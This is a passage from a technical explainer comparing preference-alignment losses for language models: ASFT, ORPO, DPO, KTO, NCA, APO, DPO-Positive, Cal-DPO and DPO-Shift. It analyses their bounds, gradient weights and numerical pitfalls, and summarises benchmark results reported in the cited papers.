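where  q = p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w)
```

The first two terms of the last line are ASFT's alignment term. The full losses therefore differ by λ log q:

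```
L_ORPO = L_ASFT + λ log q
```

Two weighted coins help to explain q. One lands heads with probability p_w and the other with probability p_l, and the desired result is heads on the first and tails on the second. Its probability is p_w(1 − p_l), while q is the probability of exactly one head. With p_w = 0.4 and p_l = 0.3:

```
desired result:      0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28
opposite result:     0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
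exactly one head:    q = 0.46

ASFT term:    −log 0.28          =  1.273
correction:    log 0.46          = −0.777
ORPO term:    −log(0.28 / 0.46)  =  0.496
```

ASFT's term is the negative log-probability of the desired result, while ORPO's is the negative log-probability of that result given that exactly one coin landed heads. Two heads or two tails count as failures under ASFT, and together they make up 54% of the outcomes here. ORPO excludes these outcomes, so its comparison doesn't depend on the common level of the two probabilities.

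Because q is a probability, log q is never positive, so the ASFT loss is never lower than the ORPO loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues state this bound for the case where p_w and p_l sum to at most 1, but the condition is unnecessary because q lies between 0 and 1 for any two probabilities. The bound therefore also holds for length-normalised probabilities, which can easily sum to more than 1.

### What the bound guarantees

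Gorbatovski and colleagues infer that minimising the ASFT loss also minimises the ORPO loss. This is true of the alignment terms in the limit, because as ASFT's term approaches zero, p_w must approach 1 and p_l must approach 0, which takes ORPO's term to zero as well. But training on real data usually stops while ASFT's term is still far from zero. ASFT's term is an upper bound on ORPO's, so lowering it part of the way need not lower ORPO's.

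| p_w | p_l | ASFT alignment term | ORPO alignment term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 2.32 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.04 | 0.026 | 3.25 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the model gives the chosen answer a clearly higher probability than the rejected one, and in the second it gives both the same probability. Between the two rows, ASFT's term falls by 40% while ORPO's quadruples. Something similar could happen in practice, since Hong and colleagues saw SFT raise the probabilities of both answers together.

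The bound guarantees the right order once ASFT's term drops below log 2, about 0.69. ORPO's term is then also below log 2, which happens only when the chosen answer is more probable than the rejected one. For ASFT's term to be below log 2, p_w(1 − p_l) must exceed 0.5, so the chosen answer needs a normalised probability above 0.5.

In the last two rows, both answers lose about nine-tenths of their probability. ASFT's alignment term reflects this drop, rising from 1.27 to 3.25, while ORPO's hardly changes, just as the DPO loss stays the same when both probabilities fall by the same factor. The full ORPO loss also rises, but only because of its separate SFT term.

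The same kind of bound applies to DPO. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, proved it for binary cross-entropy on DPO's scores, which are β times an answer's log-ratio to the reference model. Writing a for the chosen answer's score and b for minus the rejected answer's score, the proof multiplies out two brackets:

```
(1 + e⁻ᵃ)(1 + e⁻ᵇ) = 1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ + e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ
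```

The loss with separate terms is the logarithm of the left side. The pairwise loss is the logarithm of the first two terms on the right, so it is always the smaller of the two. This holds however the method scores an answer.

Subtracting a constant δ from both scores can narrow the gap between the two losses. The pairwise loss stays the same because δ cancels, and the bound is tightest when δ is halfway between the two scores. In practice, Jung and colleagues set δ to a running average over the dataset. They trained models of 1.6 and 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and used GPT-4 as the judge. Plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO. Subtracting δ improved cross-entropy in all four combinations of model and dataset, and put it ahead of DPO in two of them.

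These results suggest that a loose bound hurts performance, though the shift may have helped for another reason, since it also moves the score at which the classifier switches from "rejected" to "chosen". ASFT has no such shift, so its classifier always switches at p = 0.5, where the log-odds are zero, however probable the answers in the dataset are. In the example with p_w = 0.4 and p_l = 0.3, the best possible shift would lower ASFT's term only from 1.273 to 1.178, still far above ORPO's 0.496.

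### The published code

Wang and colleagues include a short PyTorch function for the loss. It takes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers and a weight, which they call beta. In this notation, its steps are

```
f_w   = logp_w − log1p(−exp(logp_w))
f_l   = logp_l − log1p(−exp(logp_l))
align = −logsigmoid(f_w) − logsigmoid(−f_l)
loss  = −logp_w + λ · align
```

The function log1p(u) computes log(1 + u), so the first two lines give log p − log(1 − p), the log-odds. For p_w = 0.4, logp_w is −0.916 and f_w is −0.405. The log-sigmoid in the third line converts f_w back to logp_w, −0.916. For p_l = 0.3, f_l is −0.847 and the penalty is 0.357. The alignment term is 1.273, and with λ = 0.1 the total loss is 1.044. A comment in the code describes the alignment term as a modified log-odds ratio between the two answers, but no line compares them.

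The code does not specify whether the log-probabilities are sums or averages over an answer's tokens. For long answers, the penalty works only with averages, as in the length-normalised form that Gorbatovski and colleagues list. For a rejected answer of 100 tokens with probability 0.3 each, averaging gives a penalty of 0.357. With sums, the penalty rounds to zero, so the rejected answers have no effect and the loss is the SFT loss multiplied by 1 + λ.

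Programmers can easily make this mistake because training libraries often compute log-probabilities in a separate function. The documentation for TRL, a widely used Hugging Face training library, describes such a function for ORPO, with averaging off by default. The ORPO code in another library, EasyDeL, turns averaging on before it computes the loss. DPO normally uses sums, so copying the ASFT function into a DPO program without turning averaging on would disable most of the penalty.

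Averaging makes a different numerical problem more likely. As p approaches 1, log(1 − p) falls towards minus infinity, and rounding can make the computed value infinite while the true value is still finite. If an answer's log-probability is −10⁻⁹, for example, log(1 − p) should be about −20.7, but in 32-bit arithmetic exp(−10⁻⁹) rounds to exactly 1, so the code takes the logarithm of zero. For a rejected answer, the loss becomes infinite. For a chosen answer, the loss stays finite, but computing the gradient multiplies zero by infinity, which gives an undefined value that can spread to all the model's weights. Using log1p does not help, because it improves accuracy when p is close to 0, not 1.

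Such high averages are unlikely for long answers but possible for very short ones, such as a single "Yes" to which the model already assigns a high probability. The simplified loss avoids the problem for chosen answers because it uses their log-probability and never computes 1 − p_w. For rejected answers, a programmer can compute 1 − p_l as −expm1(log p_l), where expm1(u) is a standard function that computes exp(u) − 1 accurately when u is near zero. The penalty still grows without limit as p_l approaches 1, so a cap on the log-probability may also be necessary.

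## Does the gradient argument for ASFT hold?

Wang and colleagues justify ASFT mainly by arguing that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones, while ASFT treats the two evenly. Their evidence is the gradient of each loss with respect to the two probabilities. But training changes the model's parameters, and the probabilities change only as a result. In the gradient with respect to the parameters, DPO gives the two answers equal weight, while ASFT nearly always gives much more weight to the chosen one.

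### The argument about DPO

The analysis comes from Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. They wanted to explain why models trained with DPO learn to avoid bad answers more readily than to write good ones, and why DPO works poorly after weak supervised fine-tuning. They write x₁ for the chosen answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and x₂ for the same ratio for the rejected answer. The DPO loss and its derivatives are then

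```
L_DPO   = −log [ x₁ᵝ / (x₁ᵝ + x₂ᵝ) ]

∂L/∂x₁  = −β x₂ᵝ / [ x₁ (x₁ᵝ + x₂ᵝ) ]
∂L/∂x₂  =  β x₂ᵝ / [ x₂ (x₁ᵝ + x₂ᵝ) ]
```

Apart from the sign, the derivatives differ only in that the first has a factor of 1/x₁ and the second a factor of 1/x₂, so the first is x₂/x₁ times the size of the second. Training is meant to raise x₁ and lower x₂, which brings this ratio below 1. Suppose the chosen answer has become twice as probable as under the reference model and the rejected answer half as probable. With β = 0.1, the derivatives are −0.023 and 0.093, so the first is a quarter the size of the second. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO mainly suppresses rejected answers and does little to promote chosen ones, but they ran no experiments to test this.

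Other papers have made the same argument. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) and *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) derive the same ratio. *InfoPO* (2025) adds that the gradient becomes extremely large as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero.

### The comparison with ASFT

Wang and colleagues extend the criticism to every loss based on the Bradley-Terry model, then take the same derivatives of ASFT's alignment term:

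```
∂L_align/∂p_w = −1 / p_w
∂L_align/∂p_l =  1 / (1 − p_l)
```

The ratio of their sizes is (1 − p_l)/p_w, which approaches 1 as p_w rises towards 1 and p_l falls towards 0. They therefore call ASFT's effect on the two answers balanced. They also compare the losses at three starting points, taken from Feng and colleagues' plots:

| Starting point | Bradley-Terry loss | ASFT alignment term |
|---|---|---|
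| Chosen answer improbable, rejected answer probable | Mainly raises the chosen answer | Raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one |
| Both probable | Changes both slightly and may get stuck | Mainly lowers the rejected answer |
| Rejected answer improbable | Mainly lowers the rejected answer further | Mainly raises the chosen answer |

From this they infer that ASFT is not sensitive to the starting model and can do without a reference model.

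### From probabilities to parameters

The derivative with respect to p_l measures how much the loss would change if p_l moved by a fixed amount. No optimiser can move p_l directly. It adjusts the parameters θ, following the gradient ∇, which collects the derivatives with respect to all of them. By the chain rule, each probability contributes its own derivative multiplied by ∇p, and

```
∇p = p · ∇log p
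```

The same identity holds for x₁ and x₂, because the reference probabilities are constants. Multiplying by x₁ and x₂ cancels the factors 1/x₁ and 1/x₂ that produced the imbalance:

```
∇L_DPO = −w · ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) + w · ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)

w = β x₂ᵝ / (x₁ᵝ + x₂ᵝ)
```

The two weights are equal and opposite. In the example, 2 × 0.023 and 0.5 × 0.093 both come to 0.047. Rafailov and colleagues had already given the gradient in this form in the original DPO paper.

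When p_l is tiny, the derivative with respect to it is huge, but a step in the parameters changes p_l only slightly. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the change in each answer's probability after one DPO step and finds it proportional to the probability itself. The paper also notes that Feng and colleagues had not quantified these changes.

To support the original argument, Yan and colleagues trained a small network that chooses among 10 answers to 4 prompts. As the rejected answers' probabilities neared zero, the derivative with respect to them rose sharply, and the chosen answers began to lose probability. But the formula makes that derivative rise whenever p_l nears zero, so the timing does not show that the larger derivative caused the drop in the chosen answers' probabilities.

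In an appendix, they carry the chain rule through to the scores the network gives each token before the softmax. They find that the gradients for the two answers are on the same scale at that point, and accept that DPO may not be numerically unstable for a single token. They maintain that the imbalance still matters for whole answers, but the cancellation holds for any probability, including that of a whole answer.

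### Why rejected answers can still fall faster

Feng and colleagues may be right about what happens under DPO even though their explanation fails. Equal weights do not guarantee equal movement. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that one small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

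```
chosen:    C · ( ‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ )
rejected:  C · ( ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖² )
```

C is a positive number, ‖g‖² is a gradient's squared length, and the inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is large when the same parameter changes would raise the probability of both answers. With invented values of 4 for ‖g_w‖², 9 for ‖g_l‖² and 5 for the inner product, the chosen answer's log-probability falls by C and the rejected answer's falls by 4C. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected answer's gradient is often longer, which makes both answers less probable.

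The softmax may partly explain the longer gradient. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.95 when p is 0.05, so training on improbable tokens does affect the network more. But the derivative never exceeds 1, whereas the factor 1/p in the original argument grows without limit as p approaches 0.

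Overlap between the answers also affects whether the correct one becomes more probable. Yuan and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. The correct answer became more probable when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", but less probable when both continued with the same words, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. Jian and colleagues tracked the expression for the chosen answer while training a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters. It began positive and turned negative, and the chosen answers' log-probability rose slowly, then fell.

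### The weights in ASFT

Multiplying ASFT's two derivatives by p_w and p_l gives

```
∇L_align = −∇log p_w + [ p_l / (1 − p_l) ] · ∇log p_l
```

The loss pushes the chosen answer up with a constant weight of 1 and pushes the rejected answer down with a weight equal to that answer's odds. The two weights are equal only when p_l, the probability of the rejected answer, is 0.5. The downward push disappears as p_l approaches 0, which is where Wang and colleagues call the loss balanced.

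The full loss includes the SFT term, so its weights are 1 + λ and λ times the odds. With λ = 0.1, the setting in the ASFT paper, they are:

| p_l | Upward weight | Downward weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.043 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.011 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.001 | 1,089 |

A larger λ reduces the ratio between the two weights, but only to a limit. For p_l = 0.3, setting λ to 1 gives weights of 2 and 0.43, and no value of λ brings the ratio below 2.3.

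Such uneven weights can produce the opposite of likelihood displacement. Yuan and colleagues generalise their formulas to losses with unequal weights, a for the chosen answer and b for the rejected one:

```
chosen:    η · ( a‖g_w‖² − b⟨g_w, g_l⟩ )
rejected:  η · ( a⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − b‖g_l‖² )
```

With step size η, the invented gradients from before, and ASFT's weights of 1.1 and 0.043, the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 4.2η and the rejected answer's by 5.1η. This narrows the gap between them, whereas DPO widened it while lowering both. The rejected answer's log-probability falls under ASFT only if the inner product of the two gradients is below about 4% of ‖g_l‖², compared with 100% under DPO. Hong and colleagues found that SFT on chosen answers also raised the probability of rejected ones, so this kind of spillover does occur in practice.

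### How length affects the downward push

These weights assume length-normalised probabilities. If p_l is instead the plain probability of the whole answer, the downward push vanishes for all but the shortest answers. With a probability of 0.3 per token, the weight in the alignment term is:

| Tokens in the rejected answer | Weight with plain probability | Weight with normalised probability |
|---|---|---|
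| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.43 |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁵³ | 0.43 |

Even at a probability of 0.9 per token, a 100-token answer has a weight of only about 3 × 10⁻⁵. ASFT without normalisation is therefore close to plain SFT even in exact arithmetic, where the penalty doesn't round to zero. DPO can use unnormalised probabilities because its weight depends on the difference between log-ratios, not on how small either probability is.

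Normalisation keeps the weight from collapsing, but the normalised log-probability is an average, so each token in an answer of n tokens receives 1/n of the weight. If the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one 400, the full loss with λ = 0.1 and p_l = 0.3 gives each chosen token a weight of 0.011 and each rejected token about 0.0001.

### Sensitivity to the starting model

The three starting points look different in terms of parameters. The next table shows one example of each, with β = 0.1 and no reference model for the Bradley-Terry loss, as in Feng and colleagues' plots.

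| p_w | p_l | Bradley-Terry: up and down | ASFT alignment term: up | ASFT alignment term: down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.055 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.050 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.044 | 1 | 0.05 |

The Bradley-Terry weight barely changes across the three rows, while ASFT's downward weight varies by a factor of about 170, so ASFT is more sensitive by this measure. The second row is possible only with normalised probabilities.

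The weight is even more uniform in actual DPO. Training starts from the reference model, so x₁ and x₂ are both initially 1 for every pair, and the weight is β/2 however probable the answers are. The starting model can still affect the result, because the gradients g_w and g_l depend on it. But Feng and colleagues' starting points apply to a loss without a reference model, so they do not explain why DPO would need good supervised fine-tuning first.

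The warning about training getting stuck when both answers are probable is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to saddle points, where all the derivatives are zero, but the Bradley-Terry derivatives in that region are small, not zero. They also used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient and so largely compensates for uniformly small gradients.

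### A temperature inside the sigmoid

With the temperature β that Gorbatovski and colleagues added, and without the separate SFT term, the loss is

```
L = −log σ(β f_w) − log σ(−β f_l)
```

Its gradient takes two steps. The derivative of the loss is −βσ(−βf_w) with respect to f_w and βσ(βf_l) with respect to f_l. Since f = log p − log(1 − p), its gradient is ∇log p / (1 − p). The weights are therefore

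```
upward:    β σ(−β f_w) / (1 − p_w)
downward:  β σ(β f_l)  / (1 − p_l)
```

With β = 1, σ(−f_w) is 1 − p_w and σ(f_l) is p_l, which brings back the original weights of 1 and p_l/(1 − p_l). Lower temperatures make the pushes more even, as the example of p_w = 0.4 and p_l = 0.3 shows:

| β | Upward weight | Downward weight | Downward divided by upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
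| 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.068 | 0.80 |

A small β brings the input of each sigmoid close to zero, so its output is close to one half whatever the probability. The two sigmoids return 0.6 and 0.3 at β = 1, and 0.51 and 0.48 at β = 0.1. The remaining difference between the upward and downward weights comes mostly from the factors 1/(1 − p). Reducing β has a larger effect when the rejected answer is improbable. With p_l = 0.01, the downward weight is 1% of the upward weight at β = 1 and 46% at β = 0.1.

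Tuning β improved ASFT's results in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests, which fits the idea that the original downward push was too weak. But a small β also makes ASFT less of an absolute-likelihood method. When z is small, −log σ(z) is approximately log 2 − z/2, so the loss becomes

```
L ≈ 2 log 2 − (β/2) · (f_w − f_l)
```

This depends only on the difference between the two scores, as a pairwise loss does. ORPO's alignment term with the same temperature has almost the same gradient. At β = 0.1, its weights in this example are 0.081 and 0.070, compared with 0.085 and 0.068 for ASFT.

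### What remains of the argument

Unlike DPO, the original ASFT loss rewards a higher absolute probability for the chosen answer. ASFT's upward weight stays at 1 + λ regardless of the gap between the answers, while DPO's weight shrinks as the gap grows.

SFT alone also provides this upward push, as does DPO with an added SFT term. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Reddit TL;DR, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers. Four losses that compare the answers but also include a term for the chosen answer's own log-probability consistently raised that log-probability. A loss can therefore keep the chosen answer's log-probability from falling without scoring the two answers separately.

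ASFT's uneven weights may have an advantage that Wang and colleagues do not claim. At the start of training, DPO pushes down a rejected answer with a weight of β/2 even if the answer is already improbable. Ren and Sutherland found that pushing down improbable answers concentrates probability on the model's most likely tokens (the squeezing effect). ASFT hardly pushes down such answers, which could limit the effect but could also mean that the model learns less from its rejected answers.

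Wang and colleagues did not test their gradient argument directly. They report that ASFT produced a larger gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected answers than ORPO did, but the size of the gap does not show which answer's likelihood changed. They also did not include DPO in the comparison.

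## Which other methods control the absolute likelihood of answers?

Many methods besides ASFT try to stop preferred answers from losing probability. Most of them keep a reference model and score each answer as DPO does:

```
r = β · log [ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]
```

Below, r_w and r_l are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, both log-probabilities fell by 50, which lowered r_w from 0.2 to −4.8 and r_l from −0.2 to −5.2 but left the DPO loss at 0.513. Applying the same fall to each alternative method shows how strongly it responds.

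Most of the results below come from the papers that proposed the methods, and each paper did its own tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues later tested three of the methods (NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO) under a single procedure.

### KTO: learning from single labels

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no pairs. Each training example is one answer with a label, good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each further step away from that point matters less to them. KTO applies this to the score r:

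```
good answer:  loss = w_good · σ(βz₀ − r)
bad answer:   loss = w_bad  · σ(r − βz₀)
```

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the model from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over answers the model would write. Sampling such answers is slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. If training raises a good answer's log-ratio only by making the model diverge more in general, z₀ rises too and the loss does not improve.

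The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so KTO pushes hardest on answers near the reference point and barely at all on those far from it. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a "good" answer to which the model assigns very low probability may be mislabelled. They also warn that the model may fail to learn from answers that are correct but difficult. In the running example, with z₀ = 0 and both weights at 1, the collapse in likelihood raises the total loss only from 0.90 to 1.00 and shrinks the upward push on the chosen answer by a factor of about 30, so KTO does little to reverse the collapse. If the learning rate is too high, the scores of good and bad answers both decline.

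Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback for one epoch with either KTO or DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 39.0% before this training, 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. On the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, it scored 52.6% with KTO and 44.1% with DPO. The two methods' scores were within a point of each other on general knowledge and on programming.

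Much of KTO's lead over DPO comes from the shape of its loss. Replacing KTO's sigmoid with the log-sigmoid that DPO and ASFT use lowered its GSM8K score to 42.5%. That version still scored each answer separately, but it beat DPO by only 2.5 points.

KTO also works with unbalanced data. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it still outperformed DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good answers, as long as they raised w_good to compensate (to about 13 in the most extreme case). On another dataset, OpenAssistant, they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. KTO's answers then beat the original fine-tuning answers in 63.1% of comparisons, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on the full data. This difference was within the margin of error.

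*MR-Align* (2025) adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes a method for stabilising likelihood, describes KTO as able to handle data with far fewer good examples than bad ones.

### Noise contrastive alignment

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, used the terms "relative" and "absolute" likelihood for this contrast before the ASFT paper did. Their method, NCA, turns alignment into a guessing task. Given a single answer, the task is to tell whether the ideal model or the reference model wrote it. If both sources are equally likely beforehand, and π_θ stands in for the ideal model, the probability that the answer came from the ideal model is

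```
π_θ(y|x) / [π_θ(y|x) + π_ref(y|x)] = σ( log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] )
```

NCA multiplies the log-ratio by β, which gives the score r. In a preference pair, the chosen answer serves as the example from the ideal model. Both answers also serve as examples from the reference model, with half the weight each:

```
L_NCA = −log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l)
```

The chosen answer appears in two terms that pull in opposite directions. Setting the derivative with respect to r_w to zero shows where they balance:

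```
−σ(−r_w) + ½ σ(r_w) = 0
σ(r_w) = 2 · [1 − σ(r_w)]
σ(r_w) = 2/3
r_w    = log [ (2/3) / (1/3) ] = log 2 ≈ 0.69
```

The loss raises the chosen answer's probability when its reward is below log 2 and lowers it when the reward is above log 2. With β = 0.1, a reward of log 2 means the answer is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable as under the reference model. For a 100-token answer, each token has to become only about 7% more probable on average. The rejected answer has no such target, because the derivative of the loss with respect to its reward, ½σ(r_l), is always positive. The loss therefore keeps lowering the rejected answer's probability, but more weakly as that probability falls.

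When both log-probabilities fall by 50, the NCA loss rises from 1.30 to 4.82. The upward push on the chosen answer grows more than fivefold, whereas KTO's nearly vanishes. Once an answer has lost much of its probability, the two methods behave differently because NCA uses a log-sigmoid and KTO uses a sigmoid.

NCA can also use numerical ratings of several answers to one prompt. A softmax turns the ratings into weights that sum to one. For K answers, the same calculation gives an answer with weight w a target of log(Kw). With four answers, a weight of 0.7 gives a target of 1.03 and a weight of 0.1 gives −0.92. The average weight, 0.25, gives a target of 0, which means the answer's probability should not change.

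For reasoning tasks, Chen and colleagues trained two models on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for mathematics, coding and logic. The table gives the average score over eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral, 8×7 billion parameters | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

Nearly three quarters of NCA's lead over DPO on the smaller model came from two sets of simple arithmetic word problems. On the larger model, DPO hurt performance, and NCA mainly avoided that harm. During training, the likelihood of chosen answers rose with NCA and fell with DPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference in performance, since the chosen answer to a reasoning problem is often the correct one.

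Chen and colleagues also built InfoNCA, which uses the same ratings as NCA but compares the answers with one another, and which reduces to DPO when there are only two answers. When both methods were trained on all four UltraFeedback answers, InfoNCA scored higher than NCA on general instructions, with 7.63 against 7.52 on MT-Bench and 92.4% against 90.3% on the original AlpacaEval. However, people preferred NCA's answers to DPO's 59.4% of the time, and InfoNCA's to DPO's 56.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and coding and suggest that DPO may suit general instructions better.

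### APO-Zero and the quality of the chosen answer

Raising the probability of a chosen answer helps only if the answer is better than what the model already writes. About 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, according to D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They therefore designed two losses for anchored preference optimisation (APO):

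```
L_APO-Zero = −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)
L_APO-Down =  σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)
```

APO-Zero raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-Down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more, and is meant for models that are already better than their training data. Apart from a constant, the APO-Zero loss is the KTO loss applied to a pair, with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. Like KTO's, the loss flattens at both ends, so its gradients shrink as the scores move away from zero, but it sets no finite target for the scores.

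The two losses were tested by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the largest percentage-point gain that any of 18 checkpoints reached on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers.

| Source of the answers | DPO | APO-Zero | APO-Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer, and GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of it (chosen) | 0.55 | 7.65 | −1.05 |
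| Two answers from the model itself | 4.00 | 4.65 | 3.65 |
| Answers from other, mostly weaker models | 1.10 | 0.80 | 2.70 |
| The model's own answer, and a stronger model's unrelated answer (chosen) | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

The first three rows fit the theory. APO-Zero did best when the chosen answers were better than the model's own, and APO-Down did best when they were mostly worse. In the last row, ordinary SFT on the chosen answers beat all the preference losses, with a gain of 2.45. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant differences between the two answers, which a preference loss also learns.

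The largest gap in the table, APO-Zero's 7.1-point lead over DPO with revised answers on MixEval-Hard, depends heavily on the questions. The lead shrank to 0.9 points on a later version of the benchmark, though APO-Zero's average over all checkpoints was higher in both versions.

### DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO

DPO's comparison of the two answers can remain in place while an added term protects the chosen one. DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), subtracts a penalty whenever the chosen answer drops below its reference probability:

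```
L_DPO-Positive = −log σ( r_w − r_l − c · max(0, −r_w) )
```

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. With c = 5, the fall of 50 in both log-probabilities raises the loss from 0.513 to 23.6. The penalty discourages displacement but does not rule it out. A negative r_w is multiplied by 1 + c, so with c = 5 the loss can still fall below its starting value if the rejected answer's score falls more than six times as far as the chosen one's. When r_w is positive, the loss equals DPO's.

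Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) instead sets an explicit target for each answer. Writing a and b for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, without the factor β, the loss of Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, is

```
L_Cal-DPO = −log σ(a − b) + (a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))²
```

The targets come from assigning the chosen answer a reward of ½ and the rejected one −½. In the derivation of DPO, a reward equals β times the log-ratio, apart from a constant, so dividing by β gives targets of 1/(2β) and −1/(2β). With β = 0.1, these are 5 and −5, which correspond to the chosen answer being about 148 times as probable as under the reference model and the rejected answer about 1/148 as probable. Unlike in NCA, the loss also increases when the rejected answer's log-ratio falls below its target.

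The correction that Cal-DPO adds to DPO outweighs DPO's own comparison of the two answers. At the start of training with β = 0.1, the comparison pushes each log-ratio with a strength of 0.5, while the squared terms push in the same directions with a strength of 10. Near the targets, the comparison has almost no influence. In the running example, the loss rises from 18 to about 5,018. With such settings, Cal-DPO is close to a regression that fits each answer's log-ratio separately.

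Xiao and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on summaries and dialogues, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' outputs with the SFT model's outputs and with the chosen answers. The table shows the average of the two win rates. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) adds an SFT term to a comparison that uses no reference model.

| Method | Reddit TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
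| DPO | 64.4% | 64.3% |
| DPO with an added SFT term | 62.3% | 60.3% |
| DPO-Positive | 65.9% | 63.3% |
| CPO | 66.0% | 67.9% |
| Cal-DPO | 67.5% | 69.1% |

Cal-DPO ranked first on both datasets, but keeping the chosen answer's likelihood from falling did not help consistently. DPO-Positive did better than DPO on one dataset and worse on the other, and adding an SFT term to DPO made it worse on both.

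A 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.1% on GSM8K before training on UltraFeedback, 21.8% after training with DPO, and 34.9% after training with Cal-DPO. Xiao and colleagues attribute Cal-DPO's improvement to the higher likelihood of chosen answers. But SLiC reached 33.7%, and they write its loss using only the difference between the two log-ratios. That loss stops increasing the difference once it is large enough, so limiting how far training separates the answers may matter as much as controlling each answer's likelihood.

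### DPO-Shift and its trade-off

A smaller change is to weaken the downward push on the rejected answer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's score by a factor f between 0 and 1:

```
L_DPO-Shift = −log σ( r_w − f · r_l )
```

An equal drop in both log-probabilities no longer cancels completely in the loss. A drop of 50 in each raises the loss from 0.52 to 0.63 with f = 0.95, and from 0.55 to 2.31 with f = 0.5.

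The benefit has a cost, which the earlier invented gradients make visible. With 4 for ‖g_w‖², 9 for ‖g_l‖² and 5 for their inner product, one small step changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

```
chosen:      4 − 5f
rejected:    5 − 9f
difference:  4f − 1
```

With f = 1 (DPO), the chosen answer falls by 1 and the gap between the answers grows by 3. With f = 0.75, the chosen answer rises by 0.25, but the gap grows by only 2. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that, compared with DPO, one step with f below 1 leaves the chosen answer higher whenever the inner product is positive and the gap smaller whenever the inner product is less than ‖g_l‖².

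For a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs and smaller than ‖g_l‖² for 81.7%. The trade-off therefore applies to most of the data. Setting f to 1.05 made the model produce unreadable text.

With f = 0.95, perplexity on chosen test answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the length-normalised probability, so these values correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.22 and 0.05. Despite the much higher likelihood, MT-Bench scores were no better than DPO's. Llama-3-8B scored 6.44 with f = 0.95 and 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen2-7B scored 6.88 with both.

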